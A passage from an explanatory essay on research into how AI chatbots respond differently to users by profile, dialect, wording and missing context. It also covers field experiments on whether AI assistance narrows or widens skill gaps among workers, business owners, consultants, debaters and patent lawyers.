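Tests have since become more realistic by using stored profiles, since chatbots with memory can add facts about the user to each new conversation. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on questions about people's emotions, with and without such a profile. Adding a profile significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 80.1 percent of questions correctly when the profile described a wealthy, well-connected user and 77.4 percent when it described someone facing economic or social barriers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.6 and 76.6 percent. These gaps are far smaller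 than the worst results of 2024, though the tests differ too much for a strict comparison.

A user's profile can also change how complex an explanation is. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) asked four models to explain mathematics and science problems to students with different backgrounds. All four gave more complex explanations to high-income students than to low-income ones, by 0.21 to 0.81 SD. Caste, race, gender and type of school made no significant difference in most conditions. In one comparison of American profiles, the explanations differed by about 0.6 of a school grade (11.2 against 10.6). A simpler explanation might suit a struggling student better, but income is a poor guide to who is struggling. A worker whose profile suggests low pay could likewise get simpler answers without asking for them.

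### What earlier conversations change

Most people reveal their background indirectly, through what they talk about and how. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same set of questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and the right answer never depended on who was asking.

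Both models in the study, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, answered differently depending on whose conversation came before the question. They suggested lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications. In some of the five areas, answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men.

Those shares probably overstate the effect in everyday use. For the medical and legal topics, Kearney and colleagues picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where almost any difference in context might change the answer. They also measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so the results don't show which group got better advice.

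*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that the topic, emotional tone and other language features of the earlier conversation predicted differences in models' high-stakes advice far better than the user's inferred background did. Some topics were more common in certain groups. Better-educated users brought up travel more often, while people whose schooling ended at secondary level brought up pets more often. A group could therefore get different advice because of what its members tend to chat about, even if the model does not infer their background.

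In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-5.2, a newer model, and two small open models. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race or gender through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. They also signalled race by rewriting some requests in African American English.

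The kind of signal used to convey a user's race affected the models' answers more than the race itself. The models shifted their answers in almost identical ways for Black and White users when the kind of signal was the same (a correlation of 0.98), but less similarly when different kinds of signal conveyed the same race (0.66). In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, Black users had an advantage with one kind of signal and a disadvantage with another. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) similarly found that disparities between groups depend on how researchers signal the user's identity.

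A study that uses only one kind of signal of the user's identity, such as a made-up autobiography, can easily mislead. GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black in 99 percent of cases when the prompt said so, but in fewer than 2 percent when the only clue was an earlier conversation. Its medical and legal advice did not detectably differ with the race it inferred, but the starting salaries it suggested were about $1,200 higher for users it took to be Black.

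Tonneau and colleagues varied race and gender rather than schooling, and they let the models answer only with yes, no or a number. Their results still make it doubtful that current models consistently give worse advice to people like Dan. Small, erratic changes in the answers seem more likely, and these would make his work less consistent without necessarily lowering its average quality.

### When the model has to guess

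Missing facts can lead a model to rely on stereotypes. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) looked at how models advise on students from different backgrounds. The average bias between groups was 0.19 on the study's scale when the description of a student was vague, and fell to 0.07 when the description contained concrete measures. For differences in social class and income, it fell from 0.31 to 0.08.

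Giving the models more facts did not always make them treat students equally. They blamed working-class students more than others for a lack of effort when the descriptions were vague but positive, but judged the same students more sympathetically than the comparison group when given neutral figures.

The bias in this study affected the person described in the prompt, not the person typing it, and at the insurance company the person described is the customer. If Dan writes only that a claimant is an unemployed man who says his laptop was stolen, the model has little information beyond the man's circumstances. If Ruth adds the police report, the receipt and his ten years without a claim, the model has to guess much less. Two clerks using the same chatbot could therefore treat the same customer differently.

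Less-skilled workers may leave out more information. In the Argentine chat logs, both education groups left out about the same amount, but the researchers had already loaded the facts for them. A newcomer like Dan may not know that the police report matters, and if he leaves it out, the model will have to guess, however fluent and polite his request is.

### Wording, spelling and dialect

People with the same facts can still express them differently. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to measure the effect of those differences. They took real requests for help with writing from Chinese-speaking users and had a language model translate each one into English at four skill levels, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). The levels covered content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (including spelling and punctuation). At the lowest level, one request begins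 "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". At the highest, the request is in smooth English, with nothing else changed.

The researchers sent 5,000 of these requests to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Another model, given a good translation of each original request, rated from 1 to 5 how well the response met the user's actual need.

The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their own text. But in a separate test with three other models, requests with thinner content, weaker organisation or a poorer vocabulary got responses with the same weaknesses. This is better evidence that models match their users than Anthropic's correlation is, because the request stays roughly the same while the writing changes.

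Overall quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each one-level improvement on a dimension. Zhou and colleagues left organisation out of this estimate because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions. If the effects of the remaining four add up, as their regression assumes, a user whose fluency is one level lower on all of them loses between about 0.26 and 0.46 points. That is more than the difference made by a tenfold increase in model size, which raised scores by about 0.21 points.

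Several features of the study make that comparison less alarming for an office worker. Part of the effect comes from content, and the instructions for the lowest content level asked for ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", so the estimate mixes poor wording with missing information. Human checkers rated how well 100 of the translations kept the original meaning, and the average was 4.13 out of 5, so a little of it was lost. Among requests closely matched in meaning, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse responses.

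Editing a text and writing personal messages, which are close to what Dan does, were less sensitive to content and vocabulary than other writing tasks. The ratings came from a model whose scores correlated at only 0.55 with human ones, and they covered only the first reply. Someone who gets a poor first draft can ask for a better one, though that takes time.

The 34 models were mostly small by current standards, and larger, newer models may cope better with imperfect English. Tonneau and colleagues measured how hard each prompt, including any earlier conversation, was to read. Reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic, so wording affects even GPT-5.2, though only slightly. For that model, each additional school grade of difficulty changed the chance of a yes by half a percentage point in medical questions and 0.2 points in legal ones, and lowered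 the suggested starting salary by about $250.

Dialect seems to have reduced accuracy more in older tests. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) converted multiple-choice questions into several varieties of English. On questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English, Singaporean and African American English reduced accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points for a set of yes-or-no questions and by 7 to 20 points for a broad set of exam questions.

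These figures are inflated because they count only questions the models first got right in standard English. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, so accuracy would tend to fall through regression to the mean. The figures also leave out questions the models got wrong in standard English but right in dialect. Across the full set of questions, accuracy still fell, but by less. The drop was generally largest for Gemma-2B, a very small model, and on the yes-or-no questions it was smallest for GPT-4o mini.

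Real speakers may also write differently from these test questions. A program that rewrites a standard question in dialect may produce text no one would type, in which case the model's errors partly reflect the unnatural wording. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* that most tests of dialect have used synthetic, stylised or out-of-context text, and they used recorded conversations instead.

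Changing the language of a complete question can have very little effect on how well a model answers it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on the same 866 engineering questions in Persian and in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 points higher in Persian, and Grok 4 scored 2.5 points higher in English, although Grok's advantage in English could be as large as 6 points. Exam questions contain every fact needed for the answer, but few of Dan's requests do, so this result suggests that he loses less by writing plainly than by leaving something out.

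### An experiment on finished work

None of these experiments measured whether anyone did worse work. A model may give Dan a simpler reply that helps him just as much, or a slightly worse one that he corrects before sending it. To find out, researchers would need the real first messages that new and experienced staff in the same job write about the same cases. They could then make three altered copies of each message: one with better spelling and style but no new facts, one that keeps the worker's wording and adds the missing facts, and one with an attached profile that gives a different level of education.

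The same current model would answer all four versions. Other employees would use the replies to write the letters, and supervisors would mark them. Neither group would know which version was used. If adding the facts raised marks more for newcomers' messages than for veterans', missing context would be eroding the newcomers' gains. If better spelling and style alone had that effect, poor wording would be eroding them, and software that rewrites prompts might solve the problem.

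Researchers should also check what the replies leave out. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, varies the style of a question separately from signs of how much the user knows about health, then checks whether the answer still contains what the user needs for a decision, such as thresholds, timelines and risks. This distinguishes an answer that uses simpler words from one that leaves out information. A similar test for insurance could check whether answers include the deadline for appeals or the limit on a payout.

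The experiment would have to be large. The remaining gap between education groups in Argentina was 0.139 SD, and the model's treatment of different users probably accounts for much less. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two versions, researchers would need about 1,600 letters for each. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take about 6,300 letters per version, or 25,000 in total. A department of 100 clerks who each settle 50 cases a week would write that many in five weeks.

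## Judging what the AI says

Suppose Ruth and Dan both paste the whole file on the flooded kitchen into the chatbot and get the same letter. The letter refuses the claim because the policy excludes gradual leaks, but the model missed a plumber's note saying that a pipe burst overnight. Ruth remembers the note and rewrites the letter, while Dan sends it unchanged.

Dan prompted the AI as well as Ruth did, but he still did worse work. The error could also have been subtler. For example, a letter can describe the policy accurately but be wrong for a customer who is 84 and needs a phone call. Even when the advice is sound, Dan still has to decide how to act on it, such as whether to pay at once or send an inspector first.

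Prompting skill improves the AI's reply, and judgment determines what the worker does with it. Weaknesses in the two skills need different remedies. If Dan's prompts are weak, his employer can give him a template or buy software that attaches the file automatically, and Dan doesn't have to learn anything. If he can't tell a good letter from a bad one, a template won't help him. He needs to learn more about insurance, or someone who knows the subject has to check his letters.

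Prompting and judging overlap in practice, because a user who notices a fault in the first reply can ask for a better one. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically. Novices more often delegated the task, copied the result and checked it only superficially. Experts did more to guide the AI and more to check its output, and a sample of 20 is too small to show which mattered more.

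Judging is probably more closely linked to job skill than prompting is. Ruth can spot a bad letter because she knows what a good one contains, and that same knowledge makes her good at writing letters. The correlation with job skill seems to be moderate at most for prompting but may be close to 1 for judging, so differences in judging are more likely to take away newcomers' advantage.

A small formula shows how this could happen:

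*gain per use = p × v − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × k*

Here *p* is the share of replies that are right, *v* is the value of a right reply to the worker, *d* is the share of wrong replies the worker catches, and *k* is the loss from acting on a wrong reply. Suppose a right reply saves Dan 0.8 cases' worth of work and Ruth 0.2, as it did when both used the chatbot equally well. Sending a wrong letter creates four cases' worth of work in complaints and corrections. Ruth catches 90 percent of wrong replies and Dan catches 40 percent.

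| Share of replies that are right | Ruth's gain per use | Dan's gain per use |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.02 | −0.16 |

In each row, Ruth and Dan get replies of the same quality. When 95 percent of the replies are right, Dan gains almost four times as much as Ruth, and his weak checking hardly matters. Below about 77 percent, Ruth gains more than Dan, and at 70 percent the chatbot makes him worse at his job. These numbers are invented, but a field experiment in Kenya found a pattern like the last row.

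### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, followed 640 small business owners in 2023. Most farmed or sold food or clothes. The researchers gave 322 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that ran on GPT-4 and answered business questions over WhatsApp. They surveyed all the owners about their weekly and monthly revenue and profits, three times before the assistant arrived and four times afterwards, and 97 percent answered every survey.

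On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profits, but its effect depended on how well a business had been doing before the experiment. Businesses that had been below the median did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, while those above it may have done over 15 percent better. The two effects differed by more than 0.2 SD. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because the researchers compared low performers who had the assistant with low performers who didn't.

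The evidence is stronger for the low performers' loss than for the high performers' gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 after Otis and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons they made. Low performance here also isn't the same as little schooling, since more than half of the owners had completed college.

The WhatsApp messages can be used to check whether the low performers simply asked worse questions. One owner wanted to know how to stop giving coffee on credit without offending anyone, and another how to win back customers for a motorcycle parts shop. When the researchers sorted the questions into ten topics, the two groups had a similar mix. About a fifth of each group's questions were about business ideas, and no topic's share differed by more than about five percentage points.

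The assistant had no information about an owner beyond the messages, so two owners who sent similar questions should have got similar advice, however different their businesses were. The researchers used this to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of who was asking. They concluded that the difference in results appeared to come from which advice the owners chose to carry out, rather than from the questions or the advice itself. Owners who already used ChatGPT every week did not gain detectably more or less than the others, which is further evidence against prompting practice as the explanation.

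Questions on similar topics aren't necessarily equally good. "How do I get more customers?" is a question about customers whether or not the owner also describes the shop, its prices and its rivals. Still, bad questions would be more likely to lead to useless advice than to a 10 percent loss, because an owner had to act on harmful advice to lose money.

Otis and colleagues illustrate how that could happen with a hypothetical pool of advice. One suggestion, to cut prices, is generic and tends to hurt. Another, for the owner of a gaming business to rent out new accessories, suits that business and helps. Two owners can receive the same list and get different results because they choose different suggestions from it.

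The choice may not be entirely a matter of judgment, though. An owner with no savings can cut prices but can't buy new gaming accessories. If the low performers had less cash, they may have followed the cheap advice because it was all they could afford, even when they recognised the better idea. Better prompts would not have fixed poor judgment or a lack of money. The experiment shows that the groups acted differently on similar advice, but not how much of the difference came from each.

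### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

Consultants at Boston Consulting Group were well educated and had ample resources, yet some also did worse with AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in 2023 by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 of the firm's consultants, who came from leading universities and were mostly early in their careers. The researchers call the limit of what AI can do a jagged frontier because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

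About half of the consultants worked on a task that GPT-4 could do well. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and answer 18 questions about it, which ranged from listing ideas to writing a press release. The others had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. The researchers had tested the case beforehand to make sure that GPT-4 got it wrong when given all the material.

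Each consultant first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompt engineering, which means writing effective prompts. The overview consisted of videos and documents on using GPT-4 well.

| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality of answers (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
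| Shoe task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, the overview helped a little. Quality was 33.9 percent higher than without AI for those who had seen it and 29.9 percent higher for those who hadn't, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the brand task, consultants who had seen the overview were almost 11 percentage points less likely to be right than those who had GPT-4 alone. That difference is less certain, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.10, but it suggests the overview did harm, and the overview didn't protect consultants from the trap.

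Consultants who saw the overview also spent about five minutes less on the brand task than those who had only the model. Perhaps the overview made them more confident in the model, so they checked less, although the experiment didn't test this. They had learned how to get a good answer from the model, which is different from learning when to doubt one. If Dan's employer sends him on a prompting course, he may write better letters on ordinary claims and trust the chatbot more on unusual ones.

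Wrong answers written with AI were hard to notice because they often read better than right answers written without it. Graders who didn't know the right recommendation scored each memo for coherence, meaning how clear and persuasive its argument was. Consultants who got the answer wrong with AI scored roughly 7, against just under 6 for those who got it right without AI.

The experiment is also a standard example of leveling. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported that on the shoe task, consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 43 percent with AI, and those in the upper half by 17 percent. But these figures compare each half with its own earlier scores rather than with similar consultants who had no AI, so they include some regression to the mean.

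The study's regression gives an estimate of that effect. Once the researchers accounted for who had AI, a consultant who scored one point higher than a colleague on the first task scored only 0.17 points higher on the second. AI may have caused part of this narrowing, since two thirds of the consultants had it. But even if first-task scores predicted nothing among AI users, the link would come entirely from the consultants without AI. For them it would be about 0.5, so around half of the gap would have closed without AI. AI's real leveling effect was therefore probably smaller than 43 against 17 suggests.

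The experiment shows that people can fail to see when AI is wrong, even on work they know well, but the article doesn't report whether weaker consultants did so more often on the brand task. Consultants with a year or less at the firm were 12 points less likely to get the right answer. That figure covers all three groups, including the one without AI, so it doesn't show that less-skilled workers are worse at spotting AI's mistakes.

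### Debaters who couldn't paste

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT would still narrow gaps when people had to speak for themselves rather than hand in its text. In spring 2023, 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities debated economic policy one-on-one, on questions such as whether the state should set rents. Each spoke for three minutes and then had two minutes to answer the opponent.

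Everyone debated the first round without AI. A random half then got 20 minutes of training in using ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for the remaining rounds, while the others could use the rest of the internet. Three experienced debaters or debating teachers marked each recording out of 50 without knowing what the experiment was about.

Students with ChatGPT scored 2.2 percent higher on average, which could easily be chance. ChatGPT raised scores by 11.8 percent among students on a merit scholarship, from 30.2 to 33.75 points, but by a statistically insignificant 1.5 percent among the others. Students who had done well in the first round also gained from ChatGPT, by 2.36 points, while those who had done badly didn't gain at all.

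The scholarship result rests on very few people. Only 13 percent of the 71 students with ChatGPT and 17 percent of the 71 without it had scholarships, or about nine and twelve students. A difference of three and a half points could arise if a few good debaters happened to be in one group. The split by first-round score uses the whole sample and points the same way, which makes the finding more believable. However, Roldán-Monés gives its size as 0.47 SD in one place and 0.8 SD in another. Dividing the 2.36 points by the spread of scores in the study's main results gives about 0.5, which is close to the smaller figure.

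ChatGPT strongly raised the marks judges gave the abler students for the credibility of their evidence. Among the other students, the effect on credibility was slightly negative but not significant, while the clarity of their position improved. This would make sense if the model gave everyone a tidy structure along with a mixture of good and bad evidence, and only some students could tell the good from the bad. GPT-3.5, the model they used, was known to invent references.

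Roldán-Monés attributes this partly to prompting, writing that weaker students seemed less able to prompt ChatGPT effectively. The study has no chat logs, so nobody can check this. The same marks could result from asking better questions, choosing better among the answers, or remembering more of what was on the screen. The scholarship students also felt much less short of time when they had ChatGPT, which is as consistent with faster reading as with better prompting.

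### Patent lawyers after three months

The consultants and the debaters had little time to get used to the tool. David Autor, who had argued that AI could let less expert workers do more expert work, and a group of Google researchers gave patent lawyers three months with an AI tool. They measured the quality of the lawyers' work with the tool and then their ability to find mistakes without it (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*).

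A patent application has to describe an invention accurately and claim as much protection as the law allows, and a careless word can permanently narrow that protection. Judging a draft takes years to learn. The 133 lawyers came from 11 American firms that did patent work for Google. The researchers gave 90 of them, chosen at random, InFlow, an unreleased writing tool that could rewrite passages, give feedback and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 used their usual legal software. Lawyers in both groups could take a course in AI basics and prompting, and those with the tool also got a library of prompts for patent work.

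The lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional product after about 10 days and again after about 90. Those who had InFlow used it. Patent attorneys from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Drafts written with the tool scored 0.34 SD higher in the first round and 0.38 SD higher in the second. Juniors, which the study defines as lawyers with less than seven years in practice, gained more than seniors, consistent with the familiar leveling effect.

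At the end, everyone had to correct a patent draft full of errors, without AI. An AI system had written the draft, so the exercise came close to testing how well people judge what AI produces. Seniors who had spent the three months with the tool scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors with and without the tool scored the same on average, but the scores of those who had used it were more spread out, with more strong results and more weak ones, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*

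In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Autor described the tool to *Fortune* as a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". Autor's explanation is that only lawyers who already had a mental model of the work could learn from the tool. If so, juniors' and seniors' drafts can become more alike while the gap in their ability to check a draft widens. But the juniors with AI didn't end up worse than the juniors without it; they missed a gain that the seniors had.

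Many lawyers dropped out of the experiment. Park's (2026) Korean-language summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, gives the number who finished each task.

| Task | With the tool | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the experiment | 90 | 43 | 133 |
| First draft, after about 10 days | 70 | 35 | 105 |
| Second draft, after about 90 days | 67 | 31 | 98 |
| Correcting a draft without AI | 62 | 29 | 91 |

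Nearly a third of the lawyers had dropped out by the last task, 31 percent of those with the tool and 33 percent of those without it. The similar rates suggest that neither group had a special reason to leave, but the kinds of lawyers who left may still have differed. If those who left the tool group were the ones who got nothing out of it, while those who left the other group were just busy, the results would overstate the tool's benefit. The drafting scores also come from different tasks and somewhat different sets of people, so the rise from 0.34 to 0.38 is not evidence that the benefit grew with practice.

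Attrition hurts the comparison by seniority most, because those groups were already small. Only 24 juniors did the final task, 17 with the tool and 7 without it. A simple comparison of groups that size has a standard error of about 0.45 SD, so the 95 percent interval around a result of zero runs from roughly −0.9 to +0.9. The experiment could therefore have missed a gain for juniors as large as the seniors' gain, or a loss of the same size. If one unaided junior had scored two standard deviations lower, the tool's estimated effect on juniors would have risen by almost 0.3 SD.

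The estimate of the seniors' gain is more reliable because it compares 45 lawyers with 22, but the standard error of a simple comparison is still about 0.26 SD. The study's own adjustments may make its estimate more precise. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 lawyers, which would have made the contrast between juniors and seniors much easier to trust. Google built the tool, paid for the study and employed all of Autor's co-authors. Blind marking limits how much this could have affected the scores, and Google, which had a tool to promote, had little reason to want the result on juniors.

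The drafting result is therefore fairly solid, while the contrast in learning is plausible but needs more testing. That contrast matters for Dan because judging may be the part of his job that the chatbot doesn't teach him. The support agents learned to chat faster from their software's suggestions, but nobody measured whether they got better at spotting bad suggestions.

### When weak judgment costs the most

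These studies disagree about who gains, and their settings also differ. The table compares them with the findings on support agents and the Argentine email task. The reliability given for the AI in each study is a rough judgment based on the study's design and results.

| Setting | How reliable the AI's answers were | When a mistake would come to light | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-support chats | High; the developers had trained the model on the company's own chats | Within minutes, when the customer replied | Weaker and newer agents |
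| Email to a boss in Argentina | High; the model had the right report | Not during the task | People with less schooling |
| Consultants' shoe launch | High | Not during the task | Consultants with lower first scores, partly by chance |
| Consultants' brand choice | Low, by design | Not during the task | Nobody; AI users did worse |
| Patent drafts | Good enough to raise the average | Perhaps years later, in a dispute | Juniors, while they had the tool |
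| University debates | Mixed | When the opponent answered | Abler students |
| Running a business in Kenya | Mixed | After weeks or months | Stronger businesses |

Whether a task is bounded or open-ended doesn't fully explain when weaker workers catch up and when they fall behind. The consultants' brand choice is a counterexample, because it was a bounded task with a single right answer and all the evidence in two files. Slow feedback can't be the whole explanation either. In Argentina, people with less schooling closed most of the gap even though nobody learned whether the email was right before sending it.

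Reliability fits the pattern better. In Argentina, Cruces and colleagues found that the assistant's text was usually good enough to hand in unchanged, so nobody had to judge much. In Kenya, the same list could contain both helpful and harmful advice, and the owner had to choose. The first and last rows of the table with Ruth and Dan's gains differ in this way. Seven settings that differ in many other ways can't prove that reliability explains the pattern, and the debates are a separate case because the students also had to absorb the material and perform it.

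A well-written answer can also be bad advice. The consultants' press release was good if it read well, as was much of what professionals wrote in Noy and Zhang's experiment, so users could judge most of the quality by reading the text. "Cut your prices by 10 percent" reads well too, but whether it is good advice depends on the shop's costs, rivals and customers, none of which appear in the sentence.

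Delayed feedback makes such mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a shopkeeper buys shirts for 80 shillings and sells them for 100. On an AI assistant's advice, the shopkeeper offers a 10 percent discount, and 30 percent more customers come. Revenue rises by 17 percent, but profit falls by 35 percent because each shirt now earns 10 shillings instead of 20. A shopkeeper who keeps careful accounts will notice within a month, but one who judges by the number of customers may think the advice worked.

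Dan's work is somewhere between the support chats and the Kenyan shops. When his chatbot gets a customer's name or a date wrong, the customer writes back the same day. But when it wrongly refuses a claim, some customers will appeal, while others will assume that the company knows its own policy and give up. The company counts the abandoned claims as settled, so its figures make Dan's results look better than they are.

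## Whether better models make asking matter less

The debaters in Spain used GPT-3.5 and the business owners in Kenya used GPT-4, and both models are now several generations old. Whether weaker users would still fall behind depends partly on how a newer model responds to a poor request.

Suppose Dan again types "customer angry about leak, do we pay". An older model replies with general remarks about home insurance. A better one might work out that he needs a decision on a claim and ask for the policy, or open the file itself if the company has connected it to the claims system. Dan then gets roughly the same answer as Ruth, so her careful wording no longer gives her an advantage.

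But a better model can also do more with a careful request. Ruth could ask it to go through every water claim from the past month, apply the exclusion for gradual leaks, set aside any case where a plumber mentions a burst pipe, and draft the letters. An older model would have failed at this however well she worded the request. Now she can put her knowledge of the exceptions to use, while Dan, who doesn't know them, can't write the same instructions.

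Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, split AI's effect on productivity into a part that doesn't depend on a worker's expertise and a part that grows with it. Better models would enlarge the part that doesn't depend on expertise if the first argument is right, and the part that grows with expertise if the second is right.

### Old prompts on a new model

To find out how much of a better model's benefit comes from people changing their prompts, researchers can run prompts written for the old model on the new one. Jahani and colleagues, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, did this with image generators in two experiments with 3,750 people recruited online. In the first, in December 2023, participants tried to reproduce a picture as closely as possible by describing it in words. In the second, in mid-2025, they designed a logo from a short brief,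 such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that required a pine tree, hops and barley. Everyone had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic pay.

The researchers randomly gave each participant DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 first rewrote the prompt. Participants did not know which version they had. In both experiments, people with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24 percent longer than people with DALL-E 2.

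Jahani and colleagues then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. Because the prompts were unchanged, the improvement in those images came from the model. DALL-E 3 users did better still, and the researchers attribute that extra improvement to users adapting their prompts.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from DALL-E 3 over DALL-E 2 | 0.19 SD | 0.57 SD |
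| Share due to the model | 51% | 93% |
| Share due to changed prompts | 48% | 7%, could be chance |
| Effect of hidden rewriting on the gain | −58% | +3%, could be chance |

The prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3 were no better than the others when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2. Extra detail helped only once the model could follow it, which fits the second argument. It hardly helped in the logo task, though, where many different designs can suit a brewery. In the copying task, any departure from the original is an error. Dan's letters are probably closer to the copying task, since each one has to give a particular decision and cite a particular clause.

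The logo result depends on a language model's judgments, which the researchers used because human raters disagreed so much about which logos were better.

In both experiments, the newer model narrowed the spread of results. It improved results almost twice as much near the bottom of the distribution as near the top, mostly because the model itself was better. The gain from changed prompts did not differ significantly between the bottom and the top. These figures compare the weakest results on one model with the weakest results on the other, which came from different people. They don't show how much any one person gained, or whether weak prompters were also weak at their jobs.

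Jahani and colleagues explain the narrowing with a formula for the quality of the output:

*quality = 1 − e^(−θ·s·x)*

Here θ is the model's capacity, *s* is the user's prompting skill and *x* is their prompting effort. If each unit of effort reduces the user's payoff by *k*, users who stop when more effort is no longer worthwhile get output of quality 1 − *k*/(θ·*s*). Suppose *k* is 0.05, Ruth's skill is 0.8 and Dan's is 0.4. With a model of capacity 0.5, the quality of Ruth's output is 0.875 and Dan's is 0.75. With a capacity of 1, hers is 0.94 and his is 0.875, so the gap halves.

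The gap shrinks because quality can't rise above 1. If output were θ × *s*, with no maximum, doubling the model's capacity would double the gap. The quality of a single complaint letter has a limit, but the number of claims Ruth can hand over at once does not. Both arguments may therefore be right, the first when a better model does the same job better and the second when it takes on a bigger job.

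### Software that rewrites the prompt

If Dan's requests are poor, his employer could have software improve them before they reach the model. The image experiments tested this idea with hidden rewriting. When people were copying a picture, the rewriting removed 58 percent of the newer model's benefit (confidence interval 40 to 76 percent). GPT-4 rewrote the requests without seeing the target picture, and it often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that didn't fit. When people were designing logos, rewriting made no significant difference.

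A program that rewrites "customer angry about leak, do we pay" has the same difficulty. It can turn the message into a polite, well-organised question, but it can't include the plumber's note unless it can read the file. If it fills the gap with plausible details, Dan will get advice that doesn't fit the actual claim. It could also make Ruth's already precise request worse, and she wouldn't know why because the rewriting is hidden.

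Language models have done better at expanding requests for text. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026) compared prompts written by hand to a fixed structure, covering questions such as what, why and how, with versions that a model expanded automatically. The answers matched the stated goal about equally well, with no significant difference in any of the three languages tested. The study included no ordinary users, so the result is weak evidence about requests from people who aren't sure what they want.

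### Techniques that newer models need less

Guides to prompting often recommend techniques such as including worked examples or telling the model to think step by step. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested whether such techniques still help as models improve. The researchers phrased each of 218 programming tasks in five ways and gave every version to an older and a newer model from each of three families. With three attempts per prompt, this produced 19,620 pieces of code.

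The techniques helped OpenAI's GPT-4o less than they helped GPT-3.5, and sometimes made its code worse. The newer of two small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still benefited substantially from worked examples. Results were mixed for models from the French company Mistral. Part of the difference may be that GPT-4o was much stronger than GPT-3.5, while the newer Qwen model was the same size as its predecessor.

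Tests of models newer than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, point the same way. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that beyond a certain level of capability, detailed instructions on how to reason can hinder a model, so a good prompt for GPT-4o may be a poor one for GPT-5. *GraphInstruct* (2026) tested how well models construct graphs (networks of points and links), using four prompting strategies on each model. For the strongest models, the choice of strategy explained at most 2 percent of the variation in performance. The weakest models' scores varied more than three times as much between strategies as those of the steadiest models. The overall trend is less certain, because its confidence interval just includes zero.

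*ArguAgent* (2026) found the opposite in a system that scores students' arguments in science classes. Better prompts accounted for 89 percent of the improvement in scoring and better models for 11 percent. With the same carefully developed prompt, GPT-4o-mini and the much newer GPT-5.1 scored almost identically (0.686 and 0.687, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Differences in what the prompts contained explain most of the contradiction. In the programming and graph tests, the techniques gave the model a way of working that stronger models increasingly use without instruction. The ArguAgent prompt contained five principles that its developers drew from how experts apply a marking scheme. However capable it is, a model can't infer from "mark this essay" how a particular school treats borderline answers.

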